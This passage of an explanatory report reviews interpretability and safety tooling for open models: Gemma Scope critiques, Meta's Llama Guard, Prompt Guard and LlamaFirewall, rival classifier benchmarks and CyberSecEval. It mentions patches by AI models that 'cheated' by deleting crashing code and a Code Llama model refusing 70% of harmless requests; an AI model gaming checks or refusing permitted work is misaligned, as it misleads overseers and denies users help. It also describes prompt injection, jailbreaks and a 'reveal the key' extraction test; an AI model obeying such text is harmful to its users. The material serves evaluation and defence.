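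The second experiment used real activations. Korznikov and colleagues gave each latent a random direction and let training change it only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or higher. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact while leaving related facts alone.

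A direction can change a lot in training and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point, so the experiment doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones. A direction of length 1, for example, can have a part of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and training determines where that part points. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, one design's editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the normal version. The experiment counts more against the benchmarks than against SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

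### Is detection what SAEs are for?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that DeepMind's experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs. He thought it instead tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. If that idea is false, a probe limited to a few of an SAE's latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe, even if the SAE divided Gemma's activations perfectly into concepts.

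Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. Suppose a classifier learns to predict professions from biographies, but profession and gender are correlated in its training data. A person could remove the gender latents even without examples that separate the two. But Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had since worked well on this task.

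Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using OpenAI's o1 model instead of a person. The model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and the team dropped the least relevant. AUROC on unfamiliar data rose by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. These gains were small compared with the drop in AUROC when the probes were moved to unfamiliar data.

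One of the DeepMind authors replied to Marks that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs. A slightly worse result would have been acceptable, the author said, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had missed the right concept or that "harmful intent" was not a single concept. The author agreed that the most promising uses were in discovery. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge SAEs on detection or discovery. The negative results are strong evidence for using a linear probe when someone needs a detector and has labelled examples, but they are much weaker evidence about which method helps someone who does not yet know what to look for.

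Auditing is the clearest case of not knowing what to look for. Smith and colleagues listed it among the "signs of life" for SAEs, and Marks had worked on an auditing game in which investigators search for an objective that researchers have secretly trained into a model. But Marks reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative in that game. People outside Google can't search Gemma's training data because Google has not released it. An SAE may therefore be more useful to an outsider than to the developer, even when it isn't the best tool available.

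### Safety findings made with the suite

In one of the negative studies, Farrell and colleagues showed that turning down a handful of latents can hide dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge remains in the model's weights. The method would therefore offer little protection for an open-weight model like Gemma, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the intervention. The researchers suggest that the method may still suit models that people can reach only through an API.

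Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent can have a much narrower meaning than its label suggests. One latent for "living room" scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase in English sentences, but 0.64 after the team translated the prompts into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase. A company that used a similar latent to watch for dangerous requests could miss them in other languages, and tests in English would not reveal the problem.

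The team also found flaws in the data that people use to build detectors. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one latent that looked useful responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a detector trained on them might learn little about AI writing. The team also found this flaw using an ordinary logistic regression.

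These results are useful, and some would have been harder to obtain with only the weights. But none of them revealed a previously unknown danger in Gemma that Google then had to fix. Outsiders mostly found faults in the tools and datasets, while the many-eyes argument is about faults in the released model.

### What DeepMind stopped and what it continued

The DeepMind team announced in the March 2025 post that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. It no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and had similar doubts about transcoders and crosscoders. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

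The team said it would keep using SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour and faulty datasets, and might return to SAE research if someone made progress on the core problems. It encouraged other researchers to work on specific defects and spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Its own new topics included comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

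*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, described a broader change in the team's work, from trying to reverse-engineer models towards solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that one influence was Anthropic's research on whether its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model could tell that it was being tested.

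Google released Gemma Scope 2 18 days after that post. It contained thousands of new SAEs, along with the transcoders and crosscoders that the team had doubted. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the earlier decision, links to the reasons for it, and expresses hope that the suite will be "a useful tool for the community". This is consistent with the March post, since a team can stop improving a tool and still think it worth giving away. Still, the release made it easier for outsiders to work on a method that its makers had said, nine months earlier, was getting too much attention.

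The team also used the negative results to improve the new suite. It had learned that SAEs for chat models worked better after training on actual conversations, so it trained the new chat versions that way. The March post had also described a problem with latents that were active on more than about 10% of tokens and often had no clear meaning. The usual penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, so an SAE can keep a few latents on nearly all the time if many others are almost never on. For Gemma Scope 2, the team added a penalty on high-frequency latents to prevent this.

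### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic, whose 2023 paper did much to start interest in SAEs, kept working on them for longer. In June 2026, members of its fellowship program were still developing new kinds and called SAEs "a valuable tool" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). Newer work used other methods, such as the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers without an SAE. The October edition of *Circuits Updates* describes an improved version of the lens, whose public demonstration runs on a Qwen model from Alibaba.

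On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced new priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey gives two main reasons for the change. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what a model writes. Some models have also misbehaved in incidents that included cyberattacks on real systems, and the company needs to find out why. The update adds no new evidence on whether SAEs beat simpler methods, but it shows a second major laboratory moving away from the goal that had made SAEs attractive.

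### How independent were the critics?

Google could not have stopped the outside studies, and it did not try to discourage the criticism. Its researchers cited the unfavourable results as a reason for changing their plans. That influence is better evidence of real scrutiny than a promise to read every report.

Some of the critics were close to the sponsor, however. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote the post, was the senior author of the unlearning paper. Junior researchers did much of the work for both studies through MATS, the research training program. Joshua Engels, who jointly led the probing study while at MIT, later co-wrote the DeepMind team's *Pragmatic Vision* post. People who had helped build Gemma Scope had more reason to hope for good news about it, so their negative findings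 are if anything more convincing. But the two studies cannot count as fully separate confirmations of DeepMind's own result. The Stanford-led AxBench team and the random-baseline team were more clearly outsiders.

Gemma Scope also influenced which models the critics studied. Wu and colleagues say they preferred models with existing SAEs to reduce training costs, and left out Gemma 2 27B because its list of concepts was not public. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs, which took about 12 hours each on a single processor. They still chose Gemma 2 2B as their main model, following earlier research, but also tested a Llama model.

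Google influenced what the critics studied more than what they concluded. They were free to find that SAEs performed badly, but most of them were still asking how well SAEs perform. One of their central questions, whether SAEs find a model's true concepts, had been on DeepMind's list of open problems in 2024. Gemma Scope made one set of questions about Gemma unusually easy to answer, but SAEs were already popular before it existed, and some of these researchers would probably have studied them anyway.

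## How do Meta's Purple Llama safety classifiers work, and who checks them?

Unlike Google's Gemma Scope, which is for studying a model's internals, Meta's Purple Llama is mostly for filtering what goes into and comes out of a model. When Meta launched the project on 7 December 2023, people had downloaded its open Llama models more than 100 million times. Meta wanted to "level the playing field" for deployers, the companies and programmers who build products on such models, so that they could all follow its recommended safety practices.

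Purple Llama is named after purple teaming, a security exercise that combines the work of a red team, which attacks a system, and a blue team, which defends it. The first release contained a set of cybersecurity tests called CyberSecEval and a safety classifier called Llama Guard. Meta named AMD, Google Cloud, Hugging Face, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia among its partners, and promised permissive licences that would allow research and commercial use. It advised deployers to check all model inputs and outputs.

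Meta released most of the later tools with new Llama models. The AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety at Meta* describes the set that accompanied Llama 3, and Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) announced the April 2025 set.

| Date | Component | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Llama Guard | Labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe |
| April 2024 | Llama Guard 2 | Does the same with a hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium |
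| April 2024 | Code Shield | Filters out insecure code that a model writes |
| July 2024 | Llama Guard 3 | Covers eight languages and the misuse of search and code tools |
| July 2024 | Prompt Guard | Detects attempts to manipulate a model |
| April 2025 | Llama Guard 4 | Judges images as well as text |
| April 2025 | Prompt Guard 2 | Updates Prompt Guard and adds a smaller, faster version |
| April 2025 | LlamaFirewall | Runs several guards together around an AI agent |

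LlamaFirewall combines three tools, according to The Hacker News (2025). Prompt Guard 2 screens incoming text, Code Shield scans the code an agent writes, and the third examines the agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked its goal.

### How Llama Guard judges a conversation

Llama Guard is itself a language model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) built it by fine-tuning the smallest version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, to do one task. It makes each judgment in four steps.

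1. The deployer's software writes an instruction to judge either the user's message or the AI model's reply.
2. It adds a numbered list of hazard categories, with a description of what each one forbids and allows. The first version had six: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.
3. It adds the conversation.
4. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe" it adds a second line with the numbers of the categories that the text violates.

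In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI model suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. Inan and colleagues knew of no earlier work that treated classifying questions and classifying replies as separate tasks.

Llama Guard also produces a score from 0 to 1. Like any language model, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the score. A deployer who blocks everything above 0.5 will stop a reply that scores 0.7, while one more worried about false alarms might set the limit at 0.8 and let it through.

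Because the hazard list is part of the input, deployers can replace it with their own. Inan and colleagues prepared Llama Guard for this by changing the lists in its training examples. Sometimes they removed the category that a text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that Llama Guard would learn to apply the list it was given. They also shuffled the numbering to stop it from memorising which number meant which hazard. Later versions use a list of 14 MLCommons categories, from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse, according to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page.

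### Training data and reported accuracy

The training and test prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset of people trying to provoke an AI system into harmful answers. An internal Llama model wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's own red team labelled the prompts and replies, producing 13,997 pairs, with three-quarters used for training and the rest for testing. Some hazards were rare. For example, only 89 prompts concerned self-harm, so the test set would have had about 22.

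Inan and colleagues measured accuracy using precision, the share of a classifier's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of harmful texts that it flags. Lowering the score needed to flag a text usually raises recall and reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises this trade-off across all score thresholds. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, and random guessing gets roughly the share of harmful texts in the test, which was 0.48 for Meta's prompts.

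Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's test prompts and 0.953 on the replies, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.764 and 0.769. The test favoured Llama Guard because Meta had labelled it by the same rules as the training data. The two tools were much closer on outside datasets. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and the OpenAI tool scored 0.856. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and the OpenAI tool scored 0.588.

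The OpenAI dataset also tested how well Llama Guard adapts to a different policy. With Meta's original hazard list, Llama Guard scored 0.837. Substituting OpenAI's categories raised the score only to 0.847, and adding two to four examples of each category raised it to 0.872. A deployer with an unusual policy should therefore expect to write examples as well as a new list of categories.

### Why most flags can be wrong

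Nearly half of Meta's test prompts were harmful, but most people who use a chatbot ask harmless questions. Suppose a deployer receives 10,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. The classifier would flag 90 harmful prompts and 396 harmless ones.

Correct flags: 90% of 100 = 90

False alarms: 4% of 9,900 = 396

Share of flags that are correct: 90 / (90 + 396) = 18.5%

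A deployer that blocked every flagged prompt would turn away more than four harmless messages for each harmful one, although the classifier sounds accurate.

The same arithmetic applies to Llama Guard's published results. At a threshold of 0.5, it had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.864 on Meta's test prompts. Given the mix of prompts in that test, it must have flagged about 11% of the harmless ones. If it made errors at the same rates on traffic that was 1% harmful, only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms, since even the harmless test prompts came from people trying to provoke bad answers. Still, a deployer cannot work out from the 0.88 precision how many harmless customer prompts the filter will flag.

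### Classifiers from other developers

Google, Alibaba and OpenAI have released their own classifiers, which differ mainly in how much of the safety policy the user can set. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), built on Gemma 2 in three sizes, detects four types of harm: sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes classifiers trained on 1.19 million examples to cover nine categories, including copyright violation and politically sensitive falsehoods. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects and has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. One version checks a reply token by token as a model writes it. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the user writes a policy instead of relying on a fixed list, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests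 that a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, but warns that the model is slow and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. OpenAI also provides ready-made policies for teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Alibaba and OpenAI both release their classifiers under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

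### Comparisons by competitors

Anyone can download these classifiers and test them without asking Meta. Many testers have their own classifier to promote. The Qwen team, for example, measured an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 100 is perfect) of 75.9 for Llama Guard 4 on English prompts. The older Llama Guard 3 scored 79.4, and the team's largest Qwen3Guard model came first with 90.0.

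Qwen3Guard's winning average combines results from two modes. Strict mode treats "controversial" texts as unsafe, loose mode treats them as safe, and the team used whichever scored better on each dataset. The published scores average 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode. A deployer who had to choose one mode would do slightly better on these datasets with PolyGuard-Qwen, a competing classifier that averaged 87.0. Both Qwen3Guard modes still outscore Llama Guard by a large margin.

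*OpenGuardrails* (2025) introduces another competitor and ranks it first in a similar table. The table's scores for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma match the Qwen team's to the decimal on all six datasets the tables share, so the OpenGuardrails developers probably copied them rather than measuring them again. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the developers of a classifier called LLaDA-Guard also rank their own model first, with an F1 of 84.9 against 75.8 for Llama Guard 4. But they credit Llama Guard with few false alarms, as version 4 correctly passed 93% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful.

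### Comparisons by independent researchers

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three sells a classifier, and their funding included a grant from the UK AI Security Institute. They wrote or collected 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, along with 300 harmless prompts. They also made a matching set of model replies that left out hate speech.

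| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% |

Llama Guard 4 was especially weak on hate speech, where it caught 42% of prompts, and on a category that includes plagiarism and academic cheating, where it caught 47%. Cheating is not on Meta's hazard list, so a miss there may only reflect a different policy. In Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the company warned that "comparing model performance is not straightforward" for this reason. Hate speech is on the list, however, so the policy does not excuse that result. ShieldGemma's short list doesn't fully explain its low score either, since it caught only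 3% of the hate speech that Google built it to detect. (Waibl and colleagues tested only the smallest of its three sizes.)

The general model in the table, gpt-oss-120b, had no special training as a classifier. The researchers gave it a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In an earlier study from the same project, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), general models consistently beat five commercial filters. The newer results partly reverse this, because the best specialised classifiers match the best general models at recognising plainly harmful content and typically work about five times faster.

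Even 300 harmless prompts are too few to measure a classifier's false-alarm rate precisely. Qwen3Guard flagged none of them, but Waibl and colleagues calculate that its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, if 1% of traffic were harmful, fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

Their first run also showed that test prompts can favour the company whose model wrote them. A small model from the French developer Mistral caught about 97% of harmful content, far ahead of the rest, but an altered Mistral model had written many of the prompts. When the researchers had a different model reword those prompts, the score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. A company that writes test prompts with its own models could give itself the same advantage unintentionally.

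Llama Guard did much worse in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten classifiers on 1,445 prompts. The three Llama Guard models, one of them a community version, passed 97–99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of the harmful ones. About three-quarters of the harmful prompts came from collections of jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks try to switch off a model's safety rules without yet asking for anything dangerous, whereas Llama Guard's list covers dangerous content. Meta offers Prompt Guard to detect jailbreaks, and a deployer who used only Llama Guard would miss many of them.

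Young also wrote 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the published prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, and Young suspects that the model's training data included published test prompts. The new prompts were probably also harder, since many disguised a harmful request as business or research. Either explanation gives deployers reason to be cautious about the high scores that developers report, which come mostly from published datasets.

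### Prompt injection

Purple Llama's best-known early critic was the programmer Simon Willison, who complained at the launch that Meta had neglected prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an application will pass to a model. If a user asks for a summary of an email, for example, the model might follow an instruction in the email to forward the user's files.

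Willison found only one mention of prompt injection, in the 27-page guide that accompanied the tools. The guide described it as "attempts to circumvent content restrictions", which confuses it with jailbreaking. He considered prompt injection far more important than the two risks CyberSecEval covered. He guessed that Meta said so little about it because its researchers, like everyone else, did not know how to fix it.

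Meta doesn't appear to have answered him directly, but its later work supports both the complaint and the guess. It released Prompt Guard seven months later, and its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page defines injection and jailbreaking separately, though the classifier labels both "malicious". In the abstract of *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's researchers cite "the absence of deterministic solutions" as a reason for adding a monitor, meaning they had no method that was certain to stop such attacks.

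Prompt Guard 2 misses many injection attacks. Waibl and colleagues tested the larger, 86-million-parameter version on two public collections of these attacks. It caught 94% of the attacks in one and 23% in the other, with very few false alarms. PIGuard, another specialised detector, caught 99% and 85%. Outsiders have also found ways to disguise harmful requests, some of which got past Prompt Guard 2 every time. In 2023, Inan and colleagues acknowledged that injection might also work on Llama Guard, because it is a language model that reads text an attacker may have written.

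### Filtering a model and examining it

Purple Llama includes both CyberSecEval, which tests models, and classifiers, which are tools for deployers. When Llama Guard blocks a reply about stealing a tiger, it helps the deployer, but the model is unchanged and would write the same reply again. These tools also don't draw people towards studying Llama in particular. Chennabasappa, one of LlamaFirewall's creators, told Help Net Security that it works with "any AI system, open or closed".

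Outsiders have scrutinised the classifiers largely independently of Meta. They chose which systems to compare, wrote their own prompts and published unflattering scores, and all they needed from Meta was the download. But, as with Gemma Scope, they mostly found faults in the sponsor's tool rather than in the released model.

Researchers can test a model by collecting thousands of its replies and counting how many a classifier labels unsafe. If they use one of Meta's classifiers, Meta has helped decide what counts as a failure. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught 95% of harmful replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but only 53% of those about scams and other manipulation. If one model gave 100 harmful replies about these weapons and another gave 100 about scams, the classifier would flag about 95 from the first and 53 from the second. The second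 model would look much safer only because Llama Guard misses more of the harmful replies about scams.

Developers can also use classifiers to train a model. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard's classifications as feedback in training and reports that the resulting model was substantially safer and about as helpful as before. This training builds the protection into the weights, though people who download them may be able to remove it by fine-tuning.

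Deployers can replace a separate filter without changing the model, which is an advantage over safety training. Meta describes Prompt Guard 2 as a drop-in replacement for the first version. This partly answers the objection that nobody can repair an open model after release, at least for deployers who install the update.

Llama Guard does not stop people who don't want a filter. Anyone running open weights can leave the classifier out, whereas customers of a closed model cannot remove one that runs on the company's servers. OpenAI likewise says that developers decide "how, if at all" to use the verdicts of its classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard can help a company that wants to keep its chatbot from giving dangerous advice to a distressed user, but someone who downloads Llama to write scam emails has no reason to install it.

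## Can a developer write the safety test that open models are judged by?

Purple Llama's classifiers label text, but its other main component, CyberSecEval, scores models. Meta wrote the test and uses it to compare Llama models with competitors' models. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) calls CyberSecEval the longest-running suite of cybersecurity tests for language models. The table gives Meta's own results for each version.

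| Version | What Meta added | Models tested | Main results at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, December 2023 | Insecure code, help with cyberattacks | Seven Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT models | 30% of code insecure, help given on 52% of attack requests |
| 2, April 2024 | Prompt injection, abuse of code interpreters, exploiting software flaws, false refusals | Llama 3, Code Llama, GPT-4, Gemini Pro | Help given on 28% of attack requests, most exploit tasks failed |
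| 3, July 2024 | Phishing, help for human hackers, autonomous attacks | Llama 3, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen 2, Mixtral and others | No significant help to human hackers |
| 4, from April 2025 | Repairing software flaws, analysing malware and threat reports | Llama 4 and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 5–11% of flaws apparently repaired |

### From a line of code to a score

The insecure-code test depends on a program called the Insecure Code Detector, which Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, describe in detail. It has 189 rules, each matching a pattern that tends to cause security problems, and it reads code without running it. The rules cover 50 kinds of weakness in eight programming languages. Meta makes and scores an autocomplete item in five steps:

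1. Meta runs the detector on a large collection of open-source code. Suppose a rule matches a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space reserved for it.
2. The ten lines before the match become the prompt.
3. The model under test continues the code.
4. The detector scans the continuation. The model fails the item if any rule matches and passes otherwise.
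5. The model's score is the share of items it passes.

For the other half of the test, which is scored the same way, a language model turns the original code into a request, such as "Write me code to parse a CSV file in C".

This can miscount. Suppose a rule matches every call to `strcpy`, and the prompt stops just before the program copies a user's name into a space that holds 16 characters, including the end-of-text marker.

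| What the model writes | Can a long name cause an overflow? | Does the rule match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the name fits, then calls `strcpy` | No | Yes | Fail |
| Copies the name in a loop without checking its length | Yes | No | Pass |
| Writes a comment and no code | No | No | Pass |

Meta could defend failing the model that checked the length, because the detector looks for risky habits rather than proven vulnerabilities. But the detector missed the unchecked loop. According to *SPLASH* (2026), pattern rules are good at finding dangerous code that is present, but a missing check often leaves nothing for a rule to match. Passing useless code is also a known problem. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives an example of a method for making code safer that produced a useless program that would pass every security test.

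Bhatt and colleagues anticipated the problem of useless code, so they also score each answer's quality by how closely it resembles the original code. But the original contains the insecure line, so a model that copies the flaw scores higher. The paper's best-known finding, that better coding models write less secure code, depends partly on this measure and may be partly an artefact of it.

The Meta team checked the detector by labelling 50 answers in each language by hand. Its precision was 96% and its recall was 79%, so the published failure rates are probably too low. If the detector flags 300 of 1,000 answers, about 288 of them are insecure. Those 288 are 79% of all the insecure answers, so the total is about 365, which makes the failure rate 36% instead of 30%.

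*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), an outside study, found much larger errors in Semgrep, one of the tools that run Meta's rules. Semgrep had a precision of 52% and a recall of 54% against human labels. The study used different code and may have used different rules, so its figures don't measure the accuracy of Meta's detector. They do show that a tool's average can look right even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Semgrep rated 60% of the samples secure and the human reviewers rated 61% secure, but they agreed on only 65% of the samples.

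Bhatt and colleagues argue that their detector is accurate enough to show a model's overall tendency. That is reasonable for large differences between models but not for small ones. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 405B wrote insecure code on 30.55% of autocomplete items, slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo's 29.84%, yet the paper says that Llama "produces less insecure code".

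Some newer tests run the code instead. *aiXamine* (2025) describes one called SecCodePLT, which checks separately whether a program works and whether it has a particular vulnerability. That would catch both the unchecked loop and the empty answer, but SecCodePLT covers only Python.

### Attack requests, refusals and injections

For the attack-help test, Meta's security staff combined sentence fragments they had written into requests. A Llama model then rewrote these into 1,000 prompts with more variety. Meta also used its own models in the scoring. A Llama model explained how an answer might help an attacker, and a Code Llama model decided whether the answer was malicious. The team checked 465 answers by hand and found that the process had 94% precision and 84% recall.

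What counts as an attack request is debatable. Some of the fragments begin with "As a security analyst" or include a request for a "benign example", and one sample prompt is a request for a script that scans a network for vulnerable services. Defenders also need such scripts, so a model could fail the test for helping a defender.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) therefore also includes harmless requests that sound suspicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, but Meta's own Code Llama 70B refused 70%.

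Version 2 also tests 15 kinds of prompt injection. In a typical item, the developer's instructions contain a secret key, the user tells the model to forget its instructions and reveal the key, and a second model checks whether the reply contains it. The paper reports the success rates of these injections inconsistently. The abstract gives 26% to 41%, the results section gives averages of 17.1% and above, and the conclusion gives 13% to 47%. The last range may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same range for requests to abuse a code interpreter. Every model clearly failed a substantial share of the tests, but the exact figures are unreliable.

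Young and Moody reviewed 13 sets of prompts that request malicious code, counting CyberSecEval as one. None reported a standard measure of how well raters agreed on what counted as a refusal. The sets also differ so much in their prompts and scoring that their refusal rates cannot be compared.

### What Project Naptime changed

In version 2's exploit tasks, the model reads a short program with a flaw and must supply an input that triggers the flaw. Most models scored zero on several kinds of task, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence "in their present states".

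Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, showed that the testing conditions explained much of the failure. Meta had given each model a whole source file and required a bare answer, with no written reasoning. Project Zero's system, Naptime, let models reason, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the system checked automatically whether it had worked. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo, where 1 is perfect:

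| Task | Meta's published score | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory corruption, with a fault removed | Not tested | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The rise from 0.05 to 1.00 is the twentyfold improvement that Project Zero announced. Repeating Meta's prompt 20 times raised the score only to 0.20, so the reasoning and tools accounted for most of the gain.

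The memory-corruption results are less dramatic. Project Zero also added a program that detects memory errors more reliably, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32. Naptime's single-attempt score was only slightly higher, at 0.36. The 20-attempt figures for Meta's prompt on these tasks also include the added program.

Glazunov and Brand then found that some of Meta's items were faulty. A function called `decode_char` crashed whenever it received an unexpected character, so a model could get credit for finding a vulnerability by sending almost any odd input. When they removed this shortcut, Naptime's best score for GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Meta's test had therefore understated models' abilities through its prompt and overstated them through its faulty items.

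Project Zero nevertheless agreed with Meta's practical conclusion, saying that the tools still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully help with security researchers' daily work. Naptime showed that Meta's low scores were weak evidence for that conclusion, because they measured what a model could do in one answer without tools. The comparison does not look like marketing for Google, which competes with Meta, because OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo beat Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on buffer overflows by 0.71 to 0.40 on a single attempt. Project Zero did not test Llama.

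Meta acknowledged Naptime within about a month. In the version 3 paper, Wan and colleagues cited the twentyfold improvement but kept the original style of prompt for the exploit tasks and left tools to future work. They discussed Naptime's tools but not the `decode_char` fault. By version 4, Meta was letting models compile code, test it and try again, though in a new defensive test. Meta's documentation for that version still lists the exploit tasks.

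### Testing hackers and phishing

In version 3, Meta tried to measure whether Llama 3 helped real attackers. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security, and gave them an hour to break into a practice computer with the help of a search engine. They then had an hour to break into a different computer with Llama 3 405B as well. Novices completed 22% more stages with Llama and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results varied so much between people that the study could have detected only a large effect.

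In 85 autonomous runs, Llama 3 models found open services on a target computer but failed to exploit any. In the phishing test, Llama 3 405B tried to trick victims played by another language model. Four people rated a sample of the conversations from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, giving Llama an average of 2.62 and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90.

These findings are now out of date. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a similar study of human hackers, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND's earlier work had also found no statistically significant benefit from AI. It concludes that by April 2026 AI had made offensive skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

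### AutoPatchBench

Version 4 put more weight on defence. Its main new test, AutoPatchBench, requires a model to repair 136 flaws in real C and C++ programs. The flaws were all found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of semi-random input until it crashes.

In its announcement of the test, Meta (2025) reported that several models produced patches that compiled and stopped the original crash for about 60% of a simpler set of 113 flaws. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for another ten minutes and compared its internal state with that of a version repaired by a human. Only 5–11% of the flaws had patches that passed both checks. Some of the failed patches had "cheated", for instance by deleting the code that crashed.

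Even the stricter checks passed too many bad patches. Security experts examined 44 patches by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the extra fuzzing. The automatic comparison passed 12 of them, but the experts accepted only five of those 12 and none of the others. This lowers Llama's success rate across all 113 flaws from 10.6% to 4.4%. Meta deserves credit for publishing this check on its own scoring, but it also suggests using the tools to reward models during training. At this error rate, seven of every 12 rewarded patches would be bad.

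AI has become much better at repairing vulnerabilities since then. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that, on a different set of 63 vulnerabilities, correct repairs rose from 33 in a 2025 test to about 45 for the best systems in early 2026.

Version 4 also includes CyberSOCEval, which Meta made with the security company CrowdStrike. Meta presents it as a guide for choosing and improving models that help security teams. In the first results, models scored about 15–28% on malware analysis and 43–53% on reasoning about threat reports, according to Cyber Security News.

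### Newer models on the old questions

Inspect Evals, the UK government's collection of AI tests, includes its own adaptation of the suite, *CyberSecEval 4*. In April 2026, its maintainers ran a small sample of the items on five models, three of which appear here.

| Test | Items run | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, from instructions | 45 | 40% | 33% | 49% |
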